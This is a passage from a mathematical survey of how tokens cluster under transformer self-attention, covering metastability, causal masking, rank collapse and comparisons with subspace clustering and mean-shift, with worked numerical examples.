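E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩)

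Each term is largest when its two tokens coincide, so E is largest exactly when all the tokens coincide. If the attention weights are divided by n instead of by their sum, E rises at a rate equal to the tokens' average squared speed. Ordinary attention differs only in multiplying each token's velocity by a positive factor, so E still rises.

The tokens could still stop before the energy reaches its maximum. For example, two tokens at opposite ends of the sphere do not move, because each pulls the other straight through the centre and tokens can only move along the sphere. But if either moves slightly to one side, they start to approach each other. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that every resting state other than a single cluster has such an escape direction, even for a continuous spread of tokens. The proof averages the second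 derivative of the energy over many directions. The average is positive, so the energy rises in at least one of them. A circle has too few directions for this argument, so the two-dimensional case needed a separate proof.

Two classical theorems complete the argument for finitely many tokens. The first is that tokens climbing a function as smooth as E always settle at a resting state. The second is that the set of starting positions that lead to a resting state with an escape direction has zero volume.

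Here the tokens all collapse to a single point, whereas in the model without normalisation they can settle at several corners of a polytope under the same value matrix. Token lengths are fixed on the sphere, so attention does not sharpen with depth as it does without normalisation, and every token still attends slightly to every other.

The result also depends on the number of tokens being finite. For a continuous distribution of tokens, Chen and colleagues prove exponentially fast convergence to one point when β is small enough and the tokens' mean is not zero. When β is at least 100, they give an example of an equilibrium with more than one cluster.

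### Clusters that last a long time

How long the tokens take to merge depends mainly on β. Consider two tight groups of equal size at an angle θ. A token gives the other group a total weight of 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))), and it turns towards that group at this weight times sin θ. In radians per unit of time, the speeds are:

| β | Groups 30° apart | Groups 90° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
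| 9 | 0.12 | 0.00012 |
| 30 | 0.009 | 0.0000000000001 |

At β = 9, groups 30 degrees apart close most of the gap in a few units of time, while groups at right angles need several hundred. At β = 30, groups at right angles need more than a hundred billion. If a layer corresponds to roughly one unit of time, no transformer is deep enough for them to merge. Such groups are called metastable clusters because they last a long time but are not the final state.

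Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that tokens starting in well-separated groups can stay near a configuration of several clusters for a time that grows exponentially with β. According to Rigollet, the groups tighten within a time proportional to β and then persist until a time exponential in β. Near such a configuration, the slope of the energy is exponentially small in β, so the tokens climb it extremely slowly. The groups then merge one pair at a time, and a plot of the energy looks like a staircase. In the limit of large β, the closest pair merges while all the other groups stand still, on a time scale of exp(β(1 − cos θ)), the same factor as in the calculation above.

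A proof that starts with separated groups doesn't explain how scattered tokens form them. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* points to a separate proof that tokens gather into loose groups when they start almost evenly spread over the sphere. In 2024, however, the bounds on how tight these groups become were too weak to meet the first proof's starting condition.

Metastability is harder to maintain with many tokens. If 10,000 tokens are all at right angles to each other and β = 9, each token gives itself only about 45 per cent of its attention, because the many small weights on the others add up. β must therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep them apart. Rigollet gives an exact threshold for one attention layer whose n input tokens all have cosine similarity ρ with each other. In the limit of large n, all the outputs point in the same direction if β is below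 log n/(1 − ρ), and they keep the angles of the inputs if β is above it. For ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, the threshold is about 18. Some models built for long texts, including Qwen, scale β with log n.

### When tokens see only earlier tokens

The causal mask in GPT-type models hides later tokens from earlier ones, so the pull between two tokens is no longer mutual and the energy argument fails. But the mask also makes it possible to study the tokens in order, starting with the first, which attends only to itself.

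If V is the identity, the first token's attention output points along the token, so the token never moves. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet prove in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* that, from almost every starting configuration, all later tokens converge to the first token's position. This holds for any Q and K, whereas the theorem without a mask needs much stricter conditions on them.

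For other value matrices, the first token usually turns towards the eigenvectors of V with the largest eigenvalue, as a vector does when it is repeatedly multiplied by V. The same pull acts on later tokens, but earlier tokens also attract them if that eigenvalue is positive and repel them if it is negative. From this, Karagodin and colleagues predict the following end states, where "top" means having the largest real part and the top eigenvalue is assumed to be real.

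| Top eigenvalue of V | Its eigenvectors fill | End state | Status in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | the whole space | the first token's starting point | proved |
| Positive | a plane or larger subspace | one point in that subspace | conjectured |
| Positive | a line | two opposite points on that line | conjectured |
| Negative | a plane or larger subspace | a cloud around that subspace | simulated |
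| Negative | a line | two clouds around opposite points | simulated |

Their Conjecture 1 is a precise version of the third row. Let Q and K be arbitrary, let V have d different positive eigenvalues, and let ξ be a unit eigenvector for the largest. The conjecture is that, for almost every starting configuration, each token converges to ξ or −ξ. The tokens would then cluster at these two points, which lie on one line through the origin. The original tokens behind the three-hyperplane theorem also turned towards a line of this kind.

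These end states can take very long to appear. When Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle with V equal to the identity and β = 64, the tokens had formed seven clusters by t = 150 and still had them at t = 500, although the theorem guarantees a single cluster eventually. A causal mask also makes it easier to see where these metastable clusters form. If a token starts far from every earlier token, almost nothing pulls on it, and Karagodin and colleagues prove that it barely moves for a long time. Later tokens gather around it. They call such tokens strong Rényi centres, after a mathematical problem about cars parking at random along a street. Some clusters in the simulation formed without a strong Rényi centre.

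The number of these centres on a sphere in d dimensions grows like β^((d−1)/2). With β = 64, this is about 8 on a circle but over 100 million in ten dimensions, far more than the number of tokens in any prompt. Karagodin and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that tokens collapse quickly into the space of a few leading eigenvectors of V. The dimension of that space would then replace d in the formula.

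### A partial proof of the two-cluster conjecture

Nguyen, Do and colleagues have proved part of Conjecture 1 in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. Their weights may change with depth, which most of the earlier theorems do not allow, but they make several assumptions:

- V is symmetric and has distinct eigenvalues. The eigenvalues may change with depth, but the eigenvectors may not.
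- The matrix QᵀK does not mix ξ with the other directions. It multiplies ξ by a positive number m₀ and acts on the rest as a number m₁ times the identity plus an antisymmetric matrix, with m₁ < m₀ + 1/(2β).
- V and QᵀK approach fixed limits, and the top eigenvalue of the limiting V is positive.

The formal theorem concerns the last token and assumes that all earlier tokens have converged to ξ or −ξ. Either the last token comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ at arbitrarily late times, or all of its coordinates fade except those along ξ and one other eigenvector, so that it approaches a plane. Among trajectories with the same fading coordinates, at most one does not keep returning close to ξ or −ξ.

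This result is weaker than the conjecture, and weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A token could keep returning without ever staying, so the theorem does not establish convergence. The theorem also assumes that the earlier tokens have converged, so its conclusion about one token is too weak to extend the argument to the next.

A companion theorem does prove convergence. It requires Q and K to be constant but doesn't restrict them otherwise. It too assumes that the earlier tokens have converged, and that their remaining error becomes negligible compared with the last token's distance from the line through ξ. For almost every start, the last token then converges to one of finitely many points. Any of these points other than ±ξ lies in a plane spanned by ξ and one other eigenvector, because the directions with larger eigenvalues outgrow the others until at most one remains besides ξ. This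 limits where a single token can come to rest, but the theorem doesn't show that many tokens spread over a shared plane.

To explain why the token then usually leaves the middle of the plane, Nguyen and colleagues compare it to a ball on a hill. Let x be its coordinate along ξ, between −1 and 1, and consider the simplified equation

dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r)

If r is fixed, a token with x above r moves to 1, one with x below r moves to −1, and one exactly at r stays there. When the weights change with depth, r also moves, and if it moves quickly enough it can keep a token away from both 1 and −1. This is why the theorem requires the weights to converge.

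The conjecture would be false if it did not require V's top eigenvalue to be positive, as Nguyen and colleagues prove with two tokens in the plane. For example, suppose Q and K are the identity, β = 9, V = diag(−1, −1.5), and the first token stays at (1, 0). The second token's own term pulls it towards the first, since −1 is the larger eigenvalue, but the first token repels it. The two effects balance when the tokens are about 24 degrees apart. If the second token starts anywhere between 0 and almost 90 degrees from the first, it comes to rest at that angle, away from both ξ and −ξ.

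In simulations with one attention head and 200 layers that satisfied the assumptions, tokens in 2, 3, 32 and 128 dimensions moved towards two opposite points. Nguyen and colleagues also tried grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, as in Llama 3. They sent 64 tokens through 5,000 identical blocks with random weights, four query heads and one shared key-value head. The tokens again tended to form two opposite clusters. But these tokens had only two dimensions, so the simulation could not show whether tokens in a space with many dimensions collapse to a plane or a line. Nguyen and colleagues say the assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models.

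### The choice of a subspace

A genuine linear subspace does appear when β is large and the tokens cover the whole sphere densely. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, study this case. A token x then attends almost only to whatever lies in its best-matching direction, KᵀQx. Some token is always there, so x receives approximately

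VKᵀQx / |KᵀQx|

The other tokens no longer appear in this expression. Attention acts like a fixed matrix, M = VKᵀQ, followed by normalisation, and every token turns towards the eigenspace of M whose eigenvalue has the largest real part. This happens on a time scale that doesn't grow with β. If that eigenspace is a plane, the tokens approach a circle in it. They end up in the same low-dimensional subspace because the same weights act on all of them, even if they don't attract each other.

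For some weight matrices, Bruno and colleagues find a second phase, on a time scale proportional to β, in which the tokens either contract into clusters within the subspace or spread out over it, depending on the weights. If clusters form, they merge pair by pair over an exponentially long time.

The tokens may also stay in the subspace but never stop moving. Suppose QᵀK is the identity, and V rotates the horizontal plane by 45 degrees and multiplies the vertical direction by 0.2. The horizontal eigenvalues have real part 0.71, so by t = 10 the vertical part of a typical token has shrunk about 160-fold relative to the horizontal part. The tokens end up on the equator and circle it for ever. Bruno and colleagues mention a similar rotation as a reason confinement to a subspace does not imply convergence.

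Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, measure how close the tokens come when M is symmetric. Their bound on the distance between the actual arrangement of the tokens and the starting arrangement projected onto the top eigenspace of M has, up to constants, the form

√(log(β + 1)/β)·e^(Ct) + e^(−ct)

The second term shrinks as the tokens approach the subspace, while the first grows as the approximation by a fixed matrix becomes less accurate. The bound is useful up to times of order log β. After that, the simulations show a different pattern. In one three-dimensional simulation with β = 30, the tokens first gathered near a circle in the top eigenspace of M. Later they moved away from it and clustered at the two points where the top eigenspace of V, a line, meets the sphere.

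These results help reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Karagodin and colleagues predict that only V determines the end state, whereas Bruno and colleagues find that Q and K matter too. The claims describe different times, although the models also differ in whether they use a causal mask.

The early phase is the relevant one for trained models, since few are deep enough to reach the later phases. But the proof assumes that tokens cover the sphere, which is hard to satisfy in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a few thousand randomly placed tokens are all nearly at right angles to any given direction, so none would lie close to the best match. The proof therefore supports the subspace picture mainly in low dimensions or with an enormous number of tokens.

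### Repulsion

When V is minus the identity, a token moves away from the tokens it attends to most. Without normalisation, all tokens shrink to the origin. Normalisation keeps them on the sphere, where they tend to spread out instead. For example, tokens spaced equally around a circle stay where they are.

If the steps from layer to layer are large, the tokens may never stop moving. In *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) multiply each token by 1 − γ, subtract γ times the average of the tokens it attends to, and normalise the result. As γ increases, an arrangement of the tokens in a polygon on the circle becomes unstable. If attention is sharp enough, the tokens then alternate between two arrangements, and at larger γ they move chaotically. At even larger γ, they form clusters that jump from layer to layer.

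A single cluster shows how such a jump works. If all tokens are at u, the update gives (1 − γ)u − γu = (1 − 2γ)u. For γ = 0.7 this is −0.4u, which normalisation turns into −u, and the next layer sends the cluster back to u. The tokens are perfectly clustered at every layer but never stop moving. When the number of tokens and the dimension grow together and attention stays diffuse, this flipping cluster appears above γ = 2/3. Below that value, the tokens settle into a simplex-like arrangement that is neither clustered nor low-dimensional, with all tokens about equally far apart.

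### Many clusters in a large space

The single-cluster theorem fixes the number of tokens and lets time go to infinity. For attractive attention, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, instead set the dimension equal to the number of tokens N, let both grow, and only then consider long times. In their model, no token attends to itself. The tokens have length √N, as after RMSNorm, so a difference of Δ in cosine similarity changes the attention score by β√N·Δ.

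Here Δ is the gap between a token's similarity to its own cluster, which is 1, and its similarity to the nearest other cluster. A token in a small cluster places at most about N·exp(−β√N·Δ) of its attention outside that cluster. With N = 4,096, β = 1 and clusters at right angles, this is less than 10⁻²³. As N grows, the bound goes to zero for any positive gap, so the clusters become fixed points. For finite N they still merge eventually, but the time this takes grows exponentially with β√N·Δ.

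Tokens that start from random positions reach these states only if β is above a threshold. Below the threshold, they collapse towards one direction. Somewhat above it, one large cluster coexists with many small ones, and at still larger β only small clusters remain.

Clustering of this kind need not reduce the dimension much. Gao and colleagues measure dimension by an effective rank, N²/Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ², where qᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of tokens i and j. If 4,096 tokens form 2,048 tight pairs, all at right angles to each other, the effective rank is 2,048, half the number of tokens. If the same pairs all lie in a narrow cone, the tokens still cluster around a set of points, but they also lie close to a line. The effective rank can then be close to 1, even though the attention pattern is equally concentrated.

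### Adding a feed-forward layer

All the theorems so far leave out the feed-forward network. In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) add one to the sphere model with a continuous distribution of tokens. They require each hidden unit's output weights to be parallel to its input weights, so that the dynamics still have an energy.

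In this model, a feed-forward network produces clusters even when attention is repulsive. Repulsive attention alone allows the tokens to spread evenly over the whole sphere, but once a feed-forward network with typical weights and a smooth activation function such as GeLU is added, a resting state consists of finitely many points. When attention attracts, the state of highest energy is a single point, and the feed-forward network alone determines its position.

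When attention repels, the tokens cannot all gather in one place. On the circle and for large β, at most about 57 per cent of the tokens can lie within 1/(2√β) radians of each other in a stable resting state. Álvarez-López and colleagues describe the possible resting states but do not prove that the tokens reach them. There is also no reason to expect feed-forward networks in trained models to satisfy the condition on the weights.

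### Rank collapse

Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, attention alone makes all tokens alike at a doubly exponential rate. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

Two tokens are enough to show this. They start again at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 1 and identity matrices, but each step now replaces each token with its weighted average. The distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.65, then to 0.07, 0.00008 and 0.00000000000015, as both converge to the point (0.5, 0.5). The collapse accelerates because similar tokens also have similar attention weights, so their averages become even more alike.

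*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou et al., 2024) extends the result to masks. If the weights stay bounded and at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens, the collapse is still at least exponentially fast. This includes causal masks and masks that let tokens attend only to their neighbours. Local masks slow the collapse because information needs several layers to travel from one end of the prompt to the other.

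Dong and colleagues had also suggested that LayerNorm makes no difference. Wu and colleagues find that this depends on the value matrices. They treat LayerNorm as only rescaling each token to length 1. If the value matrices preserve lengths and angles, and the starting tokens are linearly independent, the tokens still converge to one point under most common non-causal masks. Under a causal mask, the same holds if no two starting tokens are more than 90 degrees apart.

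Other value matrices prevent the collapse. In their smallest counterexample, two tokens in the plane attend with equal weights under a causal mask, and the value matrix sends (a, b) to (a, wa + b) with w > 1. Take w = 2 and suppose the first token has settled at (0, 1). If the second is at (−0.5, −0.87), their average is (−0.25, 0.07), which the value matrix sends to (−0.25, −0.43). Rescaling to length 1 returns the second token to (−0.5, −0.87), so it stays 150 degrees away from the first and the two still span the plane. Without the rescaling, the second token would be half as long after one layer, and its direction would change at the next.

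Wu and colleagues generalise this example. For suitable weights, the same network has equilibria of every rank from one up to the largest possible, and inputs in a set of positive volume never collapse to rank one. In their simulations, however, only a fairly small set of starting positions led to each equilibrium. They chose the weights by hand, whereas *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) is about escape from clustering through training.

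## Is attention a form of classical subspace clustering?

Researchers in statistics and computer vision worked on sorting points into flats (affine subspaces) long before the transformer. One use is separating the moving objects in a video, because the tracks of points on one rigid object lie in a three-dimensional affine subspace. Two of their methods can be compared with attention: K-flats clustering, which fits flats directly to the data, and self-expression, which represents each point as a combination of the others.

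### Fitting flats to fixed points

K-flats clustering looks for K flats A₁, …, A_K that minimise

Σᵢ minₖ dist(xᵢ, Aₖ)²

which is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest flat. (K is a number here, not the key matrix.) The user chooses the number of flats and their dimensions. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest flat.
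2. Replace each flat with the one that best fits its points.

If the flats have dimension zero, the best fit is the average of the points, and the method becomes k-means, the standard algorithm for point clusters. *k-Plane Clustering* (Mangasarian and Bradley, 1998) proposed the version for hyperplanes. A hyperplane consists of the points y with ⟨w, y⟩ = s, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Its distance from a point x is therefore |⟨w, x⟩ − s| (*K-plane clustering*, sparse-plex software documentation). The best w for a group is the direction in which its points vary least.

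Neither step can increase the objective, and there are finitely many ways to assign the points, so the algorithm stops. But it can stop at a bad answer. Take the six points (−1, −2), (−1, 0.5), (−1, 3), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 4), which lie on two vertical lines. If the first guess is vertical lines at −0.5 and 2, one round finds the right lines and the objective is zero. If the first guess is horizontal lines at heights 0 and 3, the four lower points go to one line and the two upper points to the other. After refitting, no point switches lines, so the algorithm stops with an objective of 3.32.

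The three-hyperplane theorem of Geshkovski and colleagues resembles K-flats mainly in that points end up sorted onto hyperplanes. K-flats adjusts the flats to fit fixed points, while attention moves the tokens and has no step that fits a plane to them. The theorem's hyperplanes are also parallel because V alone determines their directions, whereas K-flats lets each flat turn independently.

The attention model and K-flats can also group tokens differently. In one dimension a hyperplane is a single point, so K-flats is the same as k-means. For tokens at 1, 2 and 10, k-means with two clusters separates 10 from the others. In the attention model, all three tokens end at the same place because they all start on the positive side.

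Attention also does not implicitly minimise the K-flats objective. On the sphere, with suitable weights, it does increase an energy, but that energy does not involve planes and is largest when all the tokens coincide. The K-flats objective does tend to zero at the theorem's hyperplanes, but this means little in a large model, because any d points in d dimensions lie on a common hyperplane. With 2,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible value of the objective is already zero before the first layer.

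### Writing each point in terms of the others

Self-expression is a better candidate, since it also computes a weight for every pair of points. In sparse subspace clustering, Elhamifar and Vidal solve the following problem for each point xᵢ:

minimise Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ| subject to xᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼ and cᵢᵢ = 0

A point in an r-dimensional subspace is a combination of r other points in that subspace, provided they are in general position. There are usually many other combinations, including ones that mix points from different subspaces, but they tend to need more points. Finding the combination with the fewest points is computationally intractable, but minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is easy and tends to leave most coefficients at zero. The constraint cᵢᵢ = 0 prevents a point from being written as itself.

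To turn the coefficients into clusters, Elhamifar and Vidal build a graph in which points i and j are linked with strength |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|. If each point has nonzero coefficients only for points in its own subspace, the graph has no links between subspaces. Spectral clustering then finds the separate pieces of the graph. It uses eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the link strengths, to give each point a few new coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. A few weak links between subspaces have little effect on the clusters.

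Parallel flats need one more constraint, Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1. Among the six points above, (−1, 0.5) is halfway between (−1, −2) and (−1, 3), which gives coefficients 0.5 and 0.5. But (−1, 0.5) also equals −0.5·(1, 0) − 0.5·(1, −1), which uses only points from the other line and has the same sum of absolute values. Those coefficients add up to −1, so the new constraint rules them out.

For linear subspaces, the method provably works whenever the subspaces are independent, meaning that the dimension of their joint span is the sum of their dimensions. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for 409 independent ten-dimensional subspaces. If the subspaces are not independent but each pair meets only at the origin, Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the method still works when the angles between them are large enough. With unit-length data points, an angle above 45 degrees is enough for planes that each contain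 two perpendicular points. For ten-dimensional subspaces that each contain ten perpendicular points, the proof requires an angle above about 72 degrees.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation*, solve for all the coefficients together. With the points as the columns of a matrix X, they

minimise ‖C‖_* subject to X = XC

where the nuclear norm ‖C‖_* is the sum of the singular values of C. A small nuclear norm favours a matrix of low rank, just as a small sum of absolute values favours one with many zeros. The only solution is C = X⁺X, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. For independent subspaces it again has no links between them. The low-rank variant doesn't need a zero diagonal, because the identity matrix has the highest possible rank and the penalty already discourages it.

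The exact forms of both methods fail on a single prompt if its tokens are linearly independent, as 1,000 randomly placed tokens in 4,096 dimensions would be. No token is then a linear combination of the others, so the sparse problem has no exact solution. The low-rank problem returns the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. Both methods have versions that tolerate reconstruction errors, and only those would be useful here.

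### Attention weights as coefficients

If V is the identity, the attention output Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ has the same form as the self-expressive combination Σⱼ cᵢⱼxⱼ. René Vidal, who developed sparse subspace clustering with Elhamifar, put the parallel in the title of a 2022 paper, *Attention: Self-Expression Is All You Need*. Zhang, You and colleagues (2021), in *Learning a Self-Expressive Network for Subspace Clustering*, with Vidal among them, had already compared the two. The form is the same but nearly every property of the coefficients differs:

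| | Sparse self-expression | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | positive or negative | always positive |
| Sum | free, or one for affine subspaces | always one |
| Weight on the point itself | zero | usually substantial |
| Other zeros | most coefficients | none |
| Where the numbers come from | a minimisation for each data set | a formula with trained Q and K |
| What training or fitting rewards | reconstructing the point | the task of the whole network |

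Four points on two lines through the origin show how much this matters. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−2, 0) lie on one line, and c = (1, 1) and d = (2, 2) on the other. The sparse coefficients are easy to find because each point is a multiple of the other point on its line, and any contributions from the other line would have to cancel out. For the attention weights, let Q and K be the identity and β = 1. The dot products of a with a, b, c and d are then 1, −2, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 0.14, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by their total, 12.96, gives the first row of weights.

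| Point | Sparse coefficients on a, b, c, d | Attention weights on a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, −0.5, 0, 0 | 0.21, 0.01, 0.21, 0.57 |
| b | −2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00, 0.99, 0.00, 0.00 |
| c | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.00, 0.11, 0.84 |
| d | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |

The two methods give roughly the same result for c, whose partner is longer and points the same way. They give completely different results for a, whose partner b points the opposite way. Self-expression can still use b to represent a, but attention gives b the lowest weight of all. Point a gives 78 per cent of its attention to the other line, and its output is (1.54, 1.35), only about 4 degrees from that line. If we build a graph from the attention weights as before, its weakest division separates b from a, c and d.

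The lengths of the points exaggerate the effect but don't cause it. If all four had unit length, a would still give 57 per cent of its attention to the other line and only 5 per cent to b. (The low-rank variant, which allows self-weight as attention does, gives a = 0.2a − 0.4b and keeps the lines apart.)

Training could choose a Q and K that make a attend to b, but that would not be enough to reconstruct a. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so before V acts, the output lies in the convex hull of the tokens, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a corner of the hull is never an average of the other points. Here a lies outside the triangle formed by b, c and d, so no weighted average of those three tokens equals a. V can't correct the outputs for both a and b. If they attend only to each other, V would have to multiply b by −0.5 to give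 a, and a by −2 to give b, but a linear map must multiply both by the same number because they lie on the same line through the origin.

Zhang and colleagues' own network, SENet, shows what attention would need in order to compute self-expressive coefficients. The coefficient with which xᵢ contributes to xⱼ is

α·T(⟨u(xⱼ), v(xᵢ)⟩)

Small feed-forward networks u and v replace the matrices Q and K, and α is a constant. The function T replaces the softmax. It moves each number towards zero by a learned amount, and sets numbers within that amount of zero to zero. For example, if the amount is 1, −2 becomes −1 and 0.5 becomes 0. The coefficients can therefore be negative or zero and need not sum to one. SENet also leaves out each point's weight on itself, and it is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients.

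With these changes, its coefficients closely matched those from solving the minimisation directly. After training on images of handwritten digits, it also produced coefficients that clustered new images well. Queries and keys can therefore perform self-expression, but only with a different formula and training goal from a language model's.

### The mean-shift analogy

Mean-shift is an older clustering method that moves each point to a weighted average of the data, with more weight on nearby points:

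m(x) = Σⱼ exp(−β|x − xⱼ|²/2)·xⱼ / Σₖ exp(−β|x − xₖ|²/2)

Repeating the step moves points towards regions where the data are dense, and points that end up in the same place form a cluster. In one variant, all the points move at once and the next step averages their new positions, as attention does from layer to layer.

Expanding the square gives |x − xⱼ|² = |x|² + |xⱼ|² − 2⟨x, xⱼ⟩. The factor with |x|² is the same for every j and cancels, so the weight of xⱼ is proportional to

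exp(β⟨x, xⱼ⟩)·exp(−β|xⱼ|²/2)

If all tokens have the same length, the second factor cancels too, leaving the attention weight with Q and K equal to the identity. On the sphere, the simplified attention of the earlier theorems therefore computes exactly the mean-shift average. It then adds this average to the token and normalises, so the token moves only part of the way to the average.

Mean-shift includes a factor that discounts long tokens. Attention lacks it, so the two weight tokens differently when their lengths vary. In the four-point example, d is a long vector but not a close neighbour, so mean-shift would give it about 5 per cent of a's weight, compared with 57 per cent under attention.

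*Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) cites several works, including Vidal's, that describe attention as kernel regression. Kernel regression is a classical method that estimates the value at one point by averaging the values at other points, with weights that depend on similarity. Mean-shift uses the same kind of average, with the points' positions as the values.

The mean-shift analogy fits the point clusters on the sphere well, but it explains little about subspaces. Mean-shift groups points by distance, so there is no reason to expect it to group a and b when they are 3 units apart. It can produce parallel flats in one situation, when Q, K and V all send a subspace S to zero and act as the identity on the directions perpendicular to S. Attention then leaves a token's coordinates along S unchanged and averages only the others. If tokens gather at a few points in those other coordinates,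 they lie on a few parallel copies of S in the full space. The theorem in which V acts as a multiple of the identity on one subspace and more weakly on another has much the same structure.

### When the points can move

The guarantees for self-expression hold for fixed data, whereas every layer of a transformer changes the vectors that the next layer receives. Researchers in deep subspace clustering faced a similar situation. They trained a network to map curved data to an embedding Z, and added a self-expressive loss in the hope of making the embedding a union of linear subspaces:

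F(Z, C) = ½‖ZC − Z‖² + λθ(C)

Here the columns of Z are the embedded points, and θ is a penalty such as the sum of absolute values with the diagonal fixed at zero. *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering* (Haeffele, You and Vidal, 2020) proves that the embeddings that minimize this loss are often useless for clustering.

In the simplest failure, the network can make the embedding arbitrarily small, which drives the self-expressive loss towards zero however the points are arranged. Many of these models include a decoder that must recover the original data from the embedding, but this doesn't prevent the failure because the decoder can scale the embedding back up.

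Normalisation prevents this but allows other degenerate solutions, which Haeffele and colleagues derive for exact self-expression. If only the overall size of the embedding has a lower limit, the sparse penalty is smallest when all points but two are at the origin and those two are identical or differ only in sign. With the nuclear norm, all the points lie on a single line.

In the case most relevant to transformers, every point has the same length, as RMSNorm ensures before its learned rescaling. In the best embedding, every point then has an exact copy or an exact opposite among the others. By the triangle inequality, a combination of unit vectors can have length 1 only if the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at least 1, and a copy or an opposite achieves this minimum. A unit vector midway between two perpendicular ones needs coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, which sum to 1.41, so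 the penalty is lower for duplicates than for points spread over a plane. Both a single cluster and two opposite clusters would be optimal solutions. Tokens on the sphere almost always end up in a single cluster when Q, K and V are the identity.

The requirement to recover the data doesn't rule out these solutions. Haeffele and colleagues show that even a small encoder and decoder can embed all the points at a fixed length, almost on top of each other, and still recover the data exactly. In an experiment with 100 points on two parabolas, training with the overall size of the embedding fixed left almost all the embedded points near the origin, except two, which lay on a common line.

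They also repeated an influential set of image clustering experiments. On the Extended Yale B face images, the full model reached 96.8 per cent accuracy, and the same network without the self-expressive loss reached 97.1 per cent. Both results relied on an extra processing step applied to C before clustering. Without that step, accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent with the loss and 72.0 per cent without it. On two other image collections, the loss made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy in most comparisons.

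This critique weakens the analogy where it might seem strongest. Even if a model's attention weights reconstructed each token from a few others, that would not show that the tokens lie in several subspaces, because duplicate tokens can be reconstructed from each other in the same way. The critique does not imply that trained language models collapse tokens into duplicates, since their training does not minimise F.

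In *Deep Self-expressive Learning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a network called DELVE. Each layer holds its input H fixed, finds a coefficient matrix C as in ordinary self-expression, and outputs HC with every point rescaled to length 1. This avoids optimising the embedding and the coefficients together. They note that attention applies the same map and differs mainly in how it computes C. When the input was a set of points from a curved surface in three dimensions, 40 layers moved them close to a circle in a plane. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, DELVE reached 96.4 per cent clustering accuracy, compared with 79.5 per cent for sparse subspace clustering without these layers.

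DELVE is good evidence that repeated mixing of points can flatten curved clusters into linear subspaces when the coefficients suit the task. But without the rescaling, the points tended to collapse to the origin, and on a set of object images, accuracy rose over the first few layers and later fell. DELVE also fits a separate C to each data set, whereas a transformer uses the same Q and K to compute its attention weights for any new prompt.

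### Attention trained or built to cluster

Attention can also learn to cluster when training rewards it for doing so. Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, study tokens from a mixture of two Gaussian clouds with equal weights. The centres μ₀* and μ₁* are perpendicular unit vectors. Two attention heads each have one learned unit vector, μ₀ or μ₁, which serves as both query and key. There is no softmax, and the output of the first head for token i, with L tokens in the sequence, is

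(2λ/L) Σⱼ ⟨xᵢ, μ₀⟩⟨μ₀, xⱼ⟩xⱼ

If μ₀ equals μ₀*, both products are close to 1 for two tokens from the first cloud and close to 0 if either comes from the second. The head therefore approximately averages the tokens of its own cloud, up to the factor λ. Training minimises the squared distance between each token and the sum of the two heads' outputs, without using cluster labels.

Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that gradient descent recovers the two centres up to sign when the clouds have no spread and λ is at most (L + 1)/(L + 3). The proof requires each head to start at a right angle to the other head's centre, which one can arrange only if one already knows the centres. They extend the analysis to clouds with spread, again assuming a suitable start.

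The restriction on the start reflects an ambiguity in the reconstruction loss. When μ₀ and μ₁ are perpendicular, the sum of the two heads depends only on the plane they span. At the value of λ for which the paper describes all the minima, the pair (μ₀* + μ₁*)/√2 and (μ₀* − μ₁*)/√2 therefore gives the same loss as the true centres. The loss identifies the plane that contains the centres, but not the centres within it. In experiments, adding a penalty that separates the roles of the heads removed the need for a special start. Maulen-Soto and colleagues also show that attention with Q, K and V fixed at the identity can perform a kind of clustering without training, by replacing each token with an approximate representative of its group.

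Other researchers have built a transformer that runs k-means exactly. Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, give it two kinds of tokens, for the data points and for the current centres. Each token has extra entries for a cluster label, which are filled in for the centres and empty for the points. A layer works in two stages:

1. Each point attends to the centres and copies the label of the nearest one.
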